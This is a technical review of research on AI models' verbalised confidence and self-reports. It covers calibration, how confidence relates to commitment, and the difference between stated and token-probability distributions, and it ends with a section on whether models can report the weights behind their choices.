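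$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC for committing} - \text{AUROC for being right}.$$

A positive gap means that confidence is a better guide to what the model will do than to whether it is right. The gaps for the four models without reasoning, on two benchmarks, were:

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated category | +.05 | +.13 | +.26 |
| Stated number | −.05 | +.20 | +.25 |
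| Token probabilities | −.06 | +.02 | +.14 |

The median for stated numbers excludes one case where nearly all the numbers were identical. The token probabilities predicted commitment and correctness about equally well, so they don't show the reverse pattern. In four reasoning models on four benchmarks, the gap for stated categories was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +.16.

A positive gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, nine of them right, and ten with 60% confidence, six of them right. If it withdraws every answer below 70%, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withdraws, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only .70. The gap is .30, even though the confidence estimates only correctness.

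To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that a linear fit could predict from token probabilities, then tested what was left. For stated categories, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC .64), but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (.49). When he instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (.69) and commitment (.63). This is fairly strong evidence that stated confidence has a component linked to commitment but not to correctness. This conclusion assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence of correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models.

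The activations just after the answer show a similar difference. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at that point predicted the later decision with an AUROC of .94, but correctness with only .66. The prompt offering the model the choice came afterwards. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were .68 and .53. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that it didn't share with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

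### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments on stored confidence show when Gemma evaluates its answer and where it stores the result, while the commitment experiments show what that evaluation predicts. The findings are compatible because a model can evaluate its answer promptly, store the result and report it accurately, even if the result predicts correctness poorly. The activations just after the answer are important in both sets of experiments.

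The interpretations are harder to reconcile. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes the information beyond the log-probabilities as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In Kumaran's later tests, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't predict didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The evaluation may be richer without being more accurate. It could include the model's readiness to stand by an answer, which might depend on how familiar or fluent the answer seems, but neither study identifies the cues. The studies also used different kinds of questions. The experiments on stored confidence asked for free answers, while the tests of commitment used mostly multiple choice.

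A confidence field probably predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Even the link with standing by an answer can be weak, since the model in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* sometimes passed on questions after reporting a confidence of 90 or more. The three studies of stored confidence and abstention share a lead author, so replication by another group would be valuable.

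### A few round numbers

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used eight of the 101 values between 0 and 100 on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying text as positive or negative, and that more than half of its ratings were 95%. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of its ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly with and without reasoning, and a scale from 0 to 9 didn't solve the problem. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B wrote 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one benchmark, so almost none of those answers could be ranked by confidence.

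Confidence ratings are coarse, probably because models are biased toward certain number tokens. This limits where a user can set a cut-off. On SST-2, rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next available confidence value and reject 39.7%.

An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows this trade-off. Researchers reject the least confident share of answers, measure the accuracy of the rest, and repeat this with larger shares. The area under the curve (AUARC) is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so a higher value is better.

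Coarse ratings complicate the calculation, as the ten answers from the first section show. Four of the five answers rated 90% were right, as were two of the five rated 60%. A user can keep all ten, with an accuracy of .60, or only the five more confident ones, with an accuracy of .80. No cut-off falls in between, so the curve should stay at .60 until half the answers are gone and then jump to .80, which gives an area of .70. Some software instead joins the points with straight lines and ends the curve at an accuracy of 1, which gives an area of .80. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched from straight lines to steps, agreement among repeated answers fell from first to last among the five methods they compared.

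They also propose a way to make the ratings finer. When a model writes "95", it has given a probability to every digit it could have written in each position. Averaging over these digits gives

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability .6, 8 with probability .3 and 7 with probability .1, and the units digit is certainly 5. The tens contribute 10 × (9 × .6 + 8 × .3 + 7 × .1), or 85, and the units add 5, so the averaged confidence is 90, although the model wrote 95. Another answer for which the model wrote 95 might average 93, so averaging can separate answers with the same written confidence.

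The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, were:

| Method | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number as written | .713 | .661 | .235 | 1.7 |
| Average over the digits | .736 | .670 | .234 | 1.7 |
| Average of four written numbers | .734 | .678 | .238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the answer | .723 | .623 | .283 | 1.0 |

Averaging over the digits raised the AUARC by 2.3 points. It raised the AUROC by only .9 points and left the ECE almost unchanged, so the main benefit seems to be a better range of cut-offs to choose from. On SST-2, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Asking for two guesses, each with a confidence, gave a better AUROC (.689) and ECE (.202), but the ratings were as coarse as before.

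The calculation is approximate because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit, and an interface returns them only for the tens digit the model wrote. It also assumes that each digit is a separate token. More importantly, the method needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for the closed models where stated confidence is most useful. For those models, a user can average several written numbers, at about four times the cost.

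### Ratings of emotional states

The same averaging helps with ratings unrelated to correctness. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were at each turn of 100 conversations. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 5 and the average over the digits was 5.29. To check the ratings, the researchers trained probes on the activations of models told to act happy or sad, interested or bored, and so on.

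For happiness, the averaged rating had a correlation of .44 with the probe, compared with .35 for the most probable digit and .31 for a randomly sampled one. For interest, the figures were .39, .28 and .23. For focus and impulsivity, the gains were smaller and all the correlations were weak.

However, these correlations use activations from after the rating question, when the model is about to answer it. A user would want to know about the model's state before the question, which the ratings tracked much less closely. Where Martorell and Bianchi found a significant positive link, the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the variance in the ratings when it used activations from after the question, but only 2.0% when it used activations from before it. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe scores fell.

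Asking the question seems to be part of the problem, since it shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the previous response. The models did use the relevant activations to some extent, since steering changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only nine of the 32, and larger models did no better.

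Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models drew on their earlier state when they rated their emotions. In Gemma 3, by contrast, changing the activations before the request for a confidence rating changed the rating. Martorell and Bianchi's probes may measure the tone of the text rather than an inner state, and they tested only one wording and no ratings given after written reasoning. Still, their results show that a finer-grained rating can better reflect what the model computes after the question and still be a poor measure of what the user asked about.

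### Rewording the request

A stated confidence used to support decisions shouldn't depend much on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues tested this by keeping 99 answers from each model fixed and asking for confidence in them again with two new wordings. One asked for the probability that the answer was right, and the other for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. They compared the new ratings with those from the original second request.

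| Model | New version asks about | Average change | Answers that crossed .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Being right | .084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Being wrong | .043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Being right | .053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Being wrong | .066 | 6.1% |

Even an average change of .04 to .08 would have led a user who accepted only answers rated above .8 to make a different decision about 4% to 9% of the answers. Neither wording was consistently better. Rewording the question about being right raised the AUROC from .920 to .944 for DeepSeek Flash and lowered it from .959 to .927 for Sonnet 5.

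With so few questions, the exact rates are uncertain. The highest, 9.1%, is nine answers out of 99, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 5% to 16%. Some of the change for Sonnet 5 may also be random, because the researchers couldn't turn off random sampling in its interface. Repeating the original wording would have shown how much the ratings vary by chance.

Larger studies support the general finding, but they mostly compare whole methods or formats rather than small changes in wording. Meyer and colleagues cite two broad evaluations from 2024, by Xiong and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, which found that the prompt had large effects and that no method was best everywhere. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, another larger study, found weak correlations between three formats, which also supports the general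 finding. But Mei and colleagues found that the choice among four prompting methods mattered much less for reasoning models than earlier work had found for other models.

The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the model and on how much the request changes. Anyone who uses a confidence cut-off should keep the wording of the request fixed and choose the cut-off using ratings that the same model gave, under that wording, to answers known to be right or wrong.

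## Reporting the options the model did not choose

If a record gives only the answer Jupiter with 60% confidence, a reader can't tell how the other 40% is divided. If the record also shows that most of it belongs to Saturn, someone checking the answer could save time by starting with Saturn.

### Formats for listing alternatives

In the simplest format, the model gives a fixed number of guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as the answer. Tian and colleagues proposed it in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drawing on psychological research about the benefits of considering the opposite of one's first judgment. The format does not ensure that the probabilities are consistent. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, give an example of two guesses whose probabilities add up to 110%, although at most one can be right.

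They propose a *verbalized probability distribution* instead. The model lists every answer it considers possible, with probabilities that must add up to 1. A list of answers to an open question can't be complete, so the prompt adds "None of the above" to cover everything the model didn't name. If the planet question had no options, the model might write Jupiter .60, Saturn .25 and none of the above .15. The "other" entry in the example schema serves the same purpose.

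Asking a model for a list can also produce more varied output. Fine-tuning tends to narrow the range of what a model writes, a problem researchers call mode collapse, so five separate requests for a joke about Jupiter may produce much the same joke five times. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, instead has the model write several responses in one reply, each with a probability. A joke can't be correct or incorrect, so its probability can only describe how likely the model is to write it.

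### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A stated distribution has several numbers, so comparing it with token probabilities or samples requires a measure that combines the differences. A common choice is the *total variation distance*. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options, it is

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|P_k - Q_k|.$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each option. The sum is halved because it counts any probability that moves twice, once for the option that loses it and once for the option that gains it.

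These are the differences for the planet question:

| Option | Stated | Token | Difference | Samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Mars) | .10 | .05 | .05 | .06 | .04 |
| B (Jupiter) | .60 | .80 | .20 | .78 | .18 |
| C (Saturn) | .25 | .12 | .13 | .14 | .11 |
| D (Earth) | .05 | .03 | .02 | .02 | .03 |
| Half the total | | | **.20** | | **.18** |

The token probabilities and the samples differ by only .03. To match the token probabilities, the model would have to move .20 of the probability in its self-report from the other three planets to Jupiter.

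When a model's stated probabilities are compared with a sample of its answers, chance alone produces some distance between them. Even if the model stated its token probabilities exactly, the distance would average about .04 with 100 samples and about .14 with ten. A researcher who draws only ten answers per question could therefore mistake a perfectly accurate report for a mediocre one.

Total variation also doesn't show whether two distributions have the same top answer. Suppose one gives Jupiter .51 and Saturn .49, and another gives Jupiter .49 and Saturn .51. They are only .02 apart but have different top answers. If one gives Jupiter .95 and the other gives it .55, with the rest on Saturn, they are .40 apart but have the same top answer. A comparison should report both the distance and how often the top answers match.

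### Whether listing alternatives improves calibration

Wang and colleagues compared a single confidence, two guesses and a full distribution on five sets of questions. Three sets were multiple choice, two of them medical and one covering many subjects. The other two were open questions, which asked models to combine facts or diagnose patients. The models reasoned before reporting. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) for three of the models were:

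| Model and questions | Single confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | .425 | .393 | .202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | .630 | .570 | .331 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | .263 | .178 | .136 |
| GPT-4.1, open | .277 | .186 | .100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | .241 | .195 | .143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | .285 | .242 | .094 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-30B, showed the same pattern. Accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points between reporting a single confidence and reporting the full distribution.

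Part of the improvement may be arithmetic, because a model that would have written 95% for its first choice has to lower that number to leave room for alternatives. This reduces overconfidence even if the alternatives are arbitrary. But with the full distribution, the AUROC also rose by .012 to .112 in all eight combinations of model and question type, so the list helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

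To test the effect of the arithmetic alone, Wang and colleagues asked for a list of probabilities that didn't have to add up to 1, then divided each by the total themselves. For Qwen3-4B on multiple choice, this gave an even lower ECE than having the model do it (.145 against .202), but a worse AUROC (.645 against .670). For GPT-4.1 on open questions, the AUROC was .674 when they did the division and .718 when the model produced a valid distribution. Software can therefore provide much of the gain in calibration, but the gain in ranking seems to depend on the model weighing the answers against each other.

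Removing the "None of the above" option raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions from .331 to .501 and GPT-4.1's from .100 to .126. The option probably helped Qwen3-4B more because the smaller model was worse at listing the plausible answers. When models were less confident, they generally listed more alternatives and put more probability on "None of the above", though the trend was uneven before training.

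A list uses more tokens than a single number, but it can save computation when a user samples several responses. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Wang and colleagues summed each answer's confidence over up to 16 responses. They evaluated the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). With full distributions, they matched the best score of the strongest other method using about a sixth of the computation.

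The method did worse on olympiad mathematics. Reporting a full distribution instead of a single confidence cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, lowered its AUROC from .741 to .653 and raised its ECE from .239 to .305. Reporting two guesses also reduced accuracy, to 68.4%, and raised the ECE to .281, although the AUROC improved to .774. Wang and colleagues explain that a mathematical solution usually leads to one result, so the model has no natural alternatives to list. A person might hesitate between several titles when asked for Michael Jackson's first album, but would have to invent a second answer after working through a calculation. Further training removed most of the disadvantage.

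A form that always requires alternatives could therefore make both the answer and the report worse. To avoid this, the designer can let the model leave the field empty or have it choose its answer before listing any alternatives.

### Confidence after exploring alternatives

The models in these tests could consider several answers in their reasoning before they wrote any numbers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested how much this exploration contributes. They gave 270 questions on facts and mathematics to DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the reasoning off at a set number of tokens and, if the model stopped early, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue.

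They compared the stated confidence with *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much sampled answers disagree in meaning. The researchers draw several answers, have a language model group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree. With four groups, it can be no higher than 2, which it reaches when the groups are the same size. The 100 answers to the planet question have an entropy of 1.03.

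Podolak and Verma used ten answers for each question, which took about 220 tokens in total. The table compares this with stated confidence after no reasoning and after about the same number of tokens:

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Confidence, no reasoning | .51 | .66 |
| Facts | Confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | .53 | .84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | .47 | .89 |
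| Mathematics | Confidence, no reasoning | .27 | .59 |
| Mathematics | Confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | .56 | .73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | .25 | .86 |

The result for factual questions is more informative. Reasoning barely changed how many the model got right, but it made the model's confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Across all the questions, the AUROC rose from .56 without reasoning to .88 with the longest reasoning, the same as semantic entropy's. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, which was still overconfident.

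A second model then read only the reasoning and predicted the final answer and how likely it was. In Podolak and Verma's example, DeepSeek considers both Cambridge and London as the birthplace of Charles Babbage, then answers Cambridge with 80% confidence. The second model gives Cambridge 90% and London 10%. Overall, it could reconstruct confidences very similar to DeepSeek's own. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report, and that its stated confidence may simply summarise the alternatives that came up in its reasoning.

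The evidence doesn't quite support such a strong conclusion. An AUROC of .66 on factual questions shows that the confidence carried some information even without reasoning. The AUROC for all the questions together was .56, lower than for facts or mathematics alone, probably because the model made far more mistakes in mathematics but was not much less confident about it. In the experiments on Gemma described earlier, changing activations from before the request for confidence changed the rating. DeepSeek R1-32B learned to reason before it answers, so skipping that step may put it at a particular disadvantage. The experiment does show that this model's confidence is much more useful after the model has explored some alternatives.

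### Whether the list describes the model's own answers

Better confidence estimates don't imply that the listed alternatives are the ones the model would give. A model could list Saturn because it is a sensible rival to Jupiter, even if the model's wrong answers were nearly always Mars.

For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can test this by computing the total variation distance from the model's samples. Open questions are harder, because samples and summaries are pieces of text with no fixed options. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, developed a measure for this case. It uses a second language model, the judge, to test whether a summary contains the same information as a large set of sampled answers:

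1. Sample 50 answers to a question from the model under test.
2. Sample another answer and hide one of its words.
3. Show the judge the 50 answers and have it predict the hidden word.
4. Show the judge the summary in place of the 50 answers and have it predict the same word.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities.

In the paper's example, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister, and the hidden word is the surname in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." Given the sampled answers, the judge assigns "Barton" a probability of .78 and "Deakin" .18. Given a summary that is 70% sure of Barton but also mentions Deakin and Fisher, it assigns Barton .70 and Deakin .28, which is close enough for the summary to get a good score. If the summary had named only Barton, the judge would probably have assigned Deakin too low a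 probability.

SelfReflect repeats this for every word, except very common ones, in 50 answers to each question, then averages the distances. A lower score is better. The calculation does not use the correct answer. Barton was the first prime minister, but a summary that left out Deakin would still get a worse score because the model sometimes gives that name.

To check SelfReflect, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of known quality. SelfReflect ranked a good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and above one that was accurate but incomplete in 93.2%. When a language model rated the summaries instead, it ranked the complete version higher only 47.3% of the time. SelfReflect also ranked summaries that described the uncertainty above those that gave only the majority answer in 85.3% of cases. Its agreement with the majority of human raters was .690,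 where 1 is perfect, close to the .723 agreement between individual raters.

They then used SelfReflect to test summaries from 20 models on 3,000 questions. The baseline was the model's plain answer, with no mention of alternatives. For a one-pass summary, the model had to name the main possibilities and say which were more likely, either immediately or after reasoning about them. For the last method, the software sampled 10 or 20 answers and gave them to the model to summarise. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000:

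| Model | Plain answer | One pass | One pass with reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |

For most models, a one-pass summary described the answer distribution no better than the plain answer did, and often worse. The exceptions were small. Qwen2.5 0.5B gained two points with reasoning, but its summaries were almost seven times as long as its plain answers. Kirchhof and colleagues also tested four models trained specifically to reason. These models' summaries after reasoning scored one to 12 points worse than plain answers, while summaries of 20 samples scored six to 14 points better.

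The plain answer is a strong baseline because it is the ideal summary when the model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. But this can't fully explain the result. The model was that consistent on only 18% of the obscure questions in SimpleQA, and its one-pass summaries there still scored 99 and 100, against 95 for the plain answer and 87 for a summary of 20 samples.

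The one-pass summaries failed in two ways. Some expressed doubt when the model's sampled answers all agreed. When asked for the year of Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, Qwen2.5 72B answered 1988 in all ten of the samples shown, but its summary mentioned 1986 as another possibility. Other summaries expressed doubt but listed alternatives that didn't match the model's answers. When asked for the founding date of a Colombian municipality, the model gave ten different dates, from 1616 to 1886, but its summary listed two dates in 1679, a year that appeared in none of its answers.

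Kirchhof and colleagues counted how often the model's summaries hedged:

| Sampled answers | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 18% | 36% |
| Disagree | 7% | 39% |

They describe hedging in the summary and disagreement among the samples as nearly independent. Overall there was some relationship: the summary named several answers in 67% of cases where the samples agreed and 85% where they disagreed. On SimpleQA, however, the order was slightly reversed, at about 91% where they agreed and 88% where they disagreed. A reader who sees a hedge therefore learns little about whether the model's own answers vary.

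Training the model on good summaries didn't reliably help. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries made from samples. In one case, 20 rounds of training on trivia questions improved the score from 98 to 92 on the training questions (lower is better) but worsened it from 95 to 98 on new ones, apparently because the model had memorised individual summaries instead of learning how to describe its own answers.

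Summaries that fail as self-descriptions can still be useful for finding the right answer. On one dataset, a language model judged that 71.3% of Qwen2.5 72B's plain answers included the correct answer, compared with 74.1% of its one-pass summaries with reasoning and 76.0% of its summaries of samples. This helps to reconcile the result with Podolak and Verma's. Reasoning can bring up plausible alternatives that improve the confidence estimate, even if the model would rarely give them as its answer.

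The SelfReflect tests used prose summaries, and a form where the model puts a number beside each option might get better results. They also used open models from 2024 and 2025, so the best current models may do better. Summaries of samples are a reasonable target for both numbered forms and current models. They took about three times as long to generate as plain answers, and in a separate comparison they scored about as well as summaries written by people who had read the samples (88 against 90).

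Once the samples exist, though, the report no longer depends on the model's ability to introspect. Anyone who read the same answers could write the summary, and for questions with fixed options, a program can count the answers.

### Distributions of human opinion and preference

Researchers also ask models for distributions over answers to questions with no right answer, usually to predict how a group of people would respond. The stated distribution often predicts these responses better than the token probabilities do. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) report in *Speak vs. Know* that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) found stated distributions to be consistently closer to human ones, because token probabilities tended to concentrate on one or two options.

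Liu and colleagues confirmed this with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. Many of its questions use an ordered scale, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Their score therefore uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. On a scale of four options, moving .20 of the probability to the next option costs .20, and moving it from one end to the other costs .60, while the total variation distance is .20 in both cases. They divide the result by the longest possible move, here three steps, and subtract it from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. When they told the models which country to simulate, the results were:

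| Model | Match with survey, token probabilities | Match with survey, stated distribution | Same top answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | .765 | .875 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .804 | .865 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | .779 | .843 | 60.5% |

On average, the token probabilities and the stated distributions had different top answers for 37% of the questions. Neither was clearly better at identifying the most common human answer. On a score that gives partial credit for nearby options, the token probabilities got .748 to .813 and the stated distributions got .765 to .809.

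The advantage of the stated distribution comes from its spread. Liu and colleagues measured spread with normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, so 0 means complete agreement and 1 means an even split. The average was .766 for people, .83 to .87 for stated distributions and .17 to .51 for token probabilities. The planet example has a similar pattern, with .75 for the stated distribution and .50 for the token probabilities, but there is no reason its spread should match that of a human population.

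A flat distribution can also match a group for the wrong reason. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's stated distribution among the 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was close to evenly split on many questions, so any flat distribution would have matched it well.

To keep the spread of the stated distribution and the top answer of the token probabilities, Liu and colleagues mixed the two:

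$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}.$$

Suppose the token probabilities of three options are .70, .20 and .10, and the stated probabilities are .30, .45 and .25. The first option has the highest token probability, but the second has the highest stated probability. With a weight of .25 on the token probabilities and .75 on the stated ones, the mixture is about .40, .39 and .21, so the first option is narrowly ahead and the distribution is still fairly flat.

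Across six models and three sets of survey questions, mixing raised agreement with the top token probability from 71.6% to 95.6%. It also raised the total variation distance from human opinion from .288 to .338, so the mixture was closer to the model's own choices but less accurate about people. For OLMo, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

Liu and colleagues call the stated distribution the model's knowledge and the token probabilities its behaviour. But they get the token probabilities by asking the model to simulate a single answer from a group, and the stated distribution by asking it to express the distribution of the group's answers. Even when they name no group, they ask the model to base the distribution on "your understanding of how humans may respond". The model is therefore describing other people, so its stated distribution is not a false self-report when the top answer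 differs from the one with the highest token probability. To test whether the model can describe itself, an experimenter would have to ask how often it would choose each option and compare the reply with its sampled answers.

The claim that a model never gives the top stated answer when the two distributions disagree also holds only if the software always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, the model would sometimes give that answer.

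Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied how repeatable such distributions are. They had nine open models play a traveller with a given age and education and assign probabilities to 300 American airports as destinations. They also tested preferences for restaurants and consumer products. They gave each model the same request up to 20 times.

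The most likely destinations soon stabilized, but the rest of the list kept changing. For trips from Indianapolis, the first reply from Llama's 70-billion-parameter model listed 19 airports, and 20 replies together listed 32. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the number rose from 29 to 100. A single list is therefore a reasonable guide to the options a model ranks highest, but it may omit an unlikely option by chance.

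Huang and colleagues found that distributions differed more between Llama models of different sizes than within one model when they changed details such as the traveller's background or the season. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure that is zero for identical distributions, ranged from .36 to .50 between sizes and from .13 to .33 when the details changed. The top five destinations also rarely matched across models. Distributions this different can't all match the same travellers, so a model that gives the same distribution every time may still be wrong about people. Researchers need survey or travel data to find out which model, if any, is right.

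### Which distribution to use

The right distribution depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Purpose | Distribution | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the answer is right | Stated, with "None of the above", after some reasoning | Check calibration on answers known to be right or wrong, and use a single confidence for mathematics |
| Predict what the model would answer if asked again | Samples, or token probabilities if the model answers at once with a letter | Small samples are noisy |
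| Find other answers worth checking | A summary of samples, or a stated list if sampling costs too much | Unlikely options may be missing |
| Estimate how a group of people would answer | Stated, with the group named in the prompt | Compare it with human data, because a flat distribution can match by luck |
| Simulate one person's answer | Token probabilities or samples | They usually vary less than people do |

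The alternatives field in a structured self-report belongs in the first row unless its instructions specify otherwise. If a designer wants the field to describe the model's own behaviour, it is safer to sample the model's answers and enter their frequencies, along with the number of samples. The model's stated distribution can go in a separate field so that a program can compute its distance from the sampled frequencies.

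## Reporting what drove a choice

A reason code such as "recall" is easy to count but hard to check, because an experimenter can't switch recall off and see whether the model still answers Jupiter. A reason is checkable if it implies something about what the model would do with other inputs. A model that chooses between flats could report such reasons in three ways:

| Request | Example entry | Measurement used for scoring |
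|---|---|---|
| A weight for each factor | price 70, distance 30 | Weights fitted to many of the model's choices |
| A change that would alter the choice | B, if A's rent rose by £150 | The choice after that change, and after smaller ones |
| Whether part of the input mattered | balcony: no | The choices with and without that part |

The weights describe a pattern across many choices, while the other two entries concern a single choice. Pres and colleagues similarly distinguish describing a property that many inputs share from explaining the difference between two inputs.

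### Stated and fitted weights

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two flats, A and B, that differ only in monthly rent and distance from work. The instructions define a weight as the importance of a £100 difference in rent or a one-kilometre difference in distance. The model reports a weight of 70 for rent and 30 for distance.

A researcher can find the weights that the choices imply by fitting a formula called a logistic regression:

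$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_p p + w_d d)}},$$

where $p$ is how much cheaper A is, in hundreds of pounds, and $d$ is how much closer it is, in kilometres. When A is £100 cheaper and equally far away, the model chooses it 73% of the time, which implies that $w_p$ is 1. When the rents are equal and A is one kilometre closer, the model chooses it 88% of the time, so $w_d$ is 2. In a real study, both factors would vary at once and software would find the weights that fit best.

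The fitted weights, rescaled to add up to 100, are 33 for price and 67 for distance, so the model's report ranked the two factors in the wrong order. The error matters when the factors conflict. If A is £200 cheaper but two kilometres farther away, the stated weights favour A, while the fitted weights imply that the model will choose A only 12% of the time.

Whether the reported weights are accurate depends on how the instructions define a weight. If the model had only been asked how important each factor was, it could have been describing the flats it usually sees. If those flats typically differ by £500 in price and one kilometre in distance, price contributes 5 to a typical comparison and distance contributes 2, or 71 and 29 out of 100. The model's entry of 70 and 30 would then be almost exactly right.

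A straight line fits any two points, so two weights are too few for a meaningful correlation. Researchers therefore pool the weights from many kinds of decisions.

### Preferences that a model can't guess

A model that reports a high weight for price may simply know that most people care about price. To rule this out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 agents who each faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each agent had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute, so an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent without showing the models the weights.

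Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random weights behind the training examples at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely adopted the preferences.

In separate conversations, the models considered similar decisions but reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, because they never made a choice and reported weights in the same conversation. The researchers averaged ten reports for each agent and compared them with the fitted weights:

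| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on reporting | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own preferences, before training on reporting | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own preferences, after training on reporting | .71 | .70 |

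In the control (first row), models that had never learned the random preferences gave reports that were almost unrelated to them, so general knowledge can't explain the correlations of .54 and .50. Those correlations are still moderate, and even at .54 the reports account for only about 29% of the variance in the fitted weights. Some of the mismatch probably comes from error in the weights, since each set of five is based on only 50 choices.

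To train reporting, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the original random weights as the correct ones, not the fitted weights, because they didn't want the models to succeed by learning to report where their choices departed from the random weights. Those departures were probably towards common sense. The highest correlation they cite for people is about .80.

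The last two rows report a test of whether the training transfers to preferences that nobody had instilled. The models made choices for 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and had to rely on their own ideas of what each would like. A model could partly guess its weights from what people usually want, but training on random weights wouldn't have taught it more about people's tastes, so something else must explain the improvement. The model may have gained better access to its weights, or it may only have learned to use the scale better. Every decision was also between two options with five attributes, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of reasons.

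### Naming the most important factor

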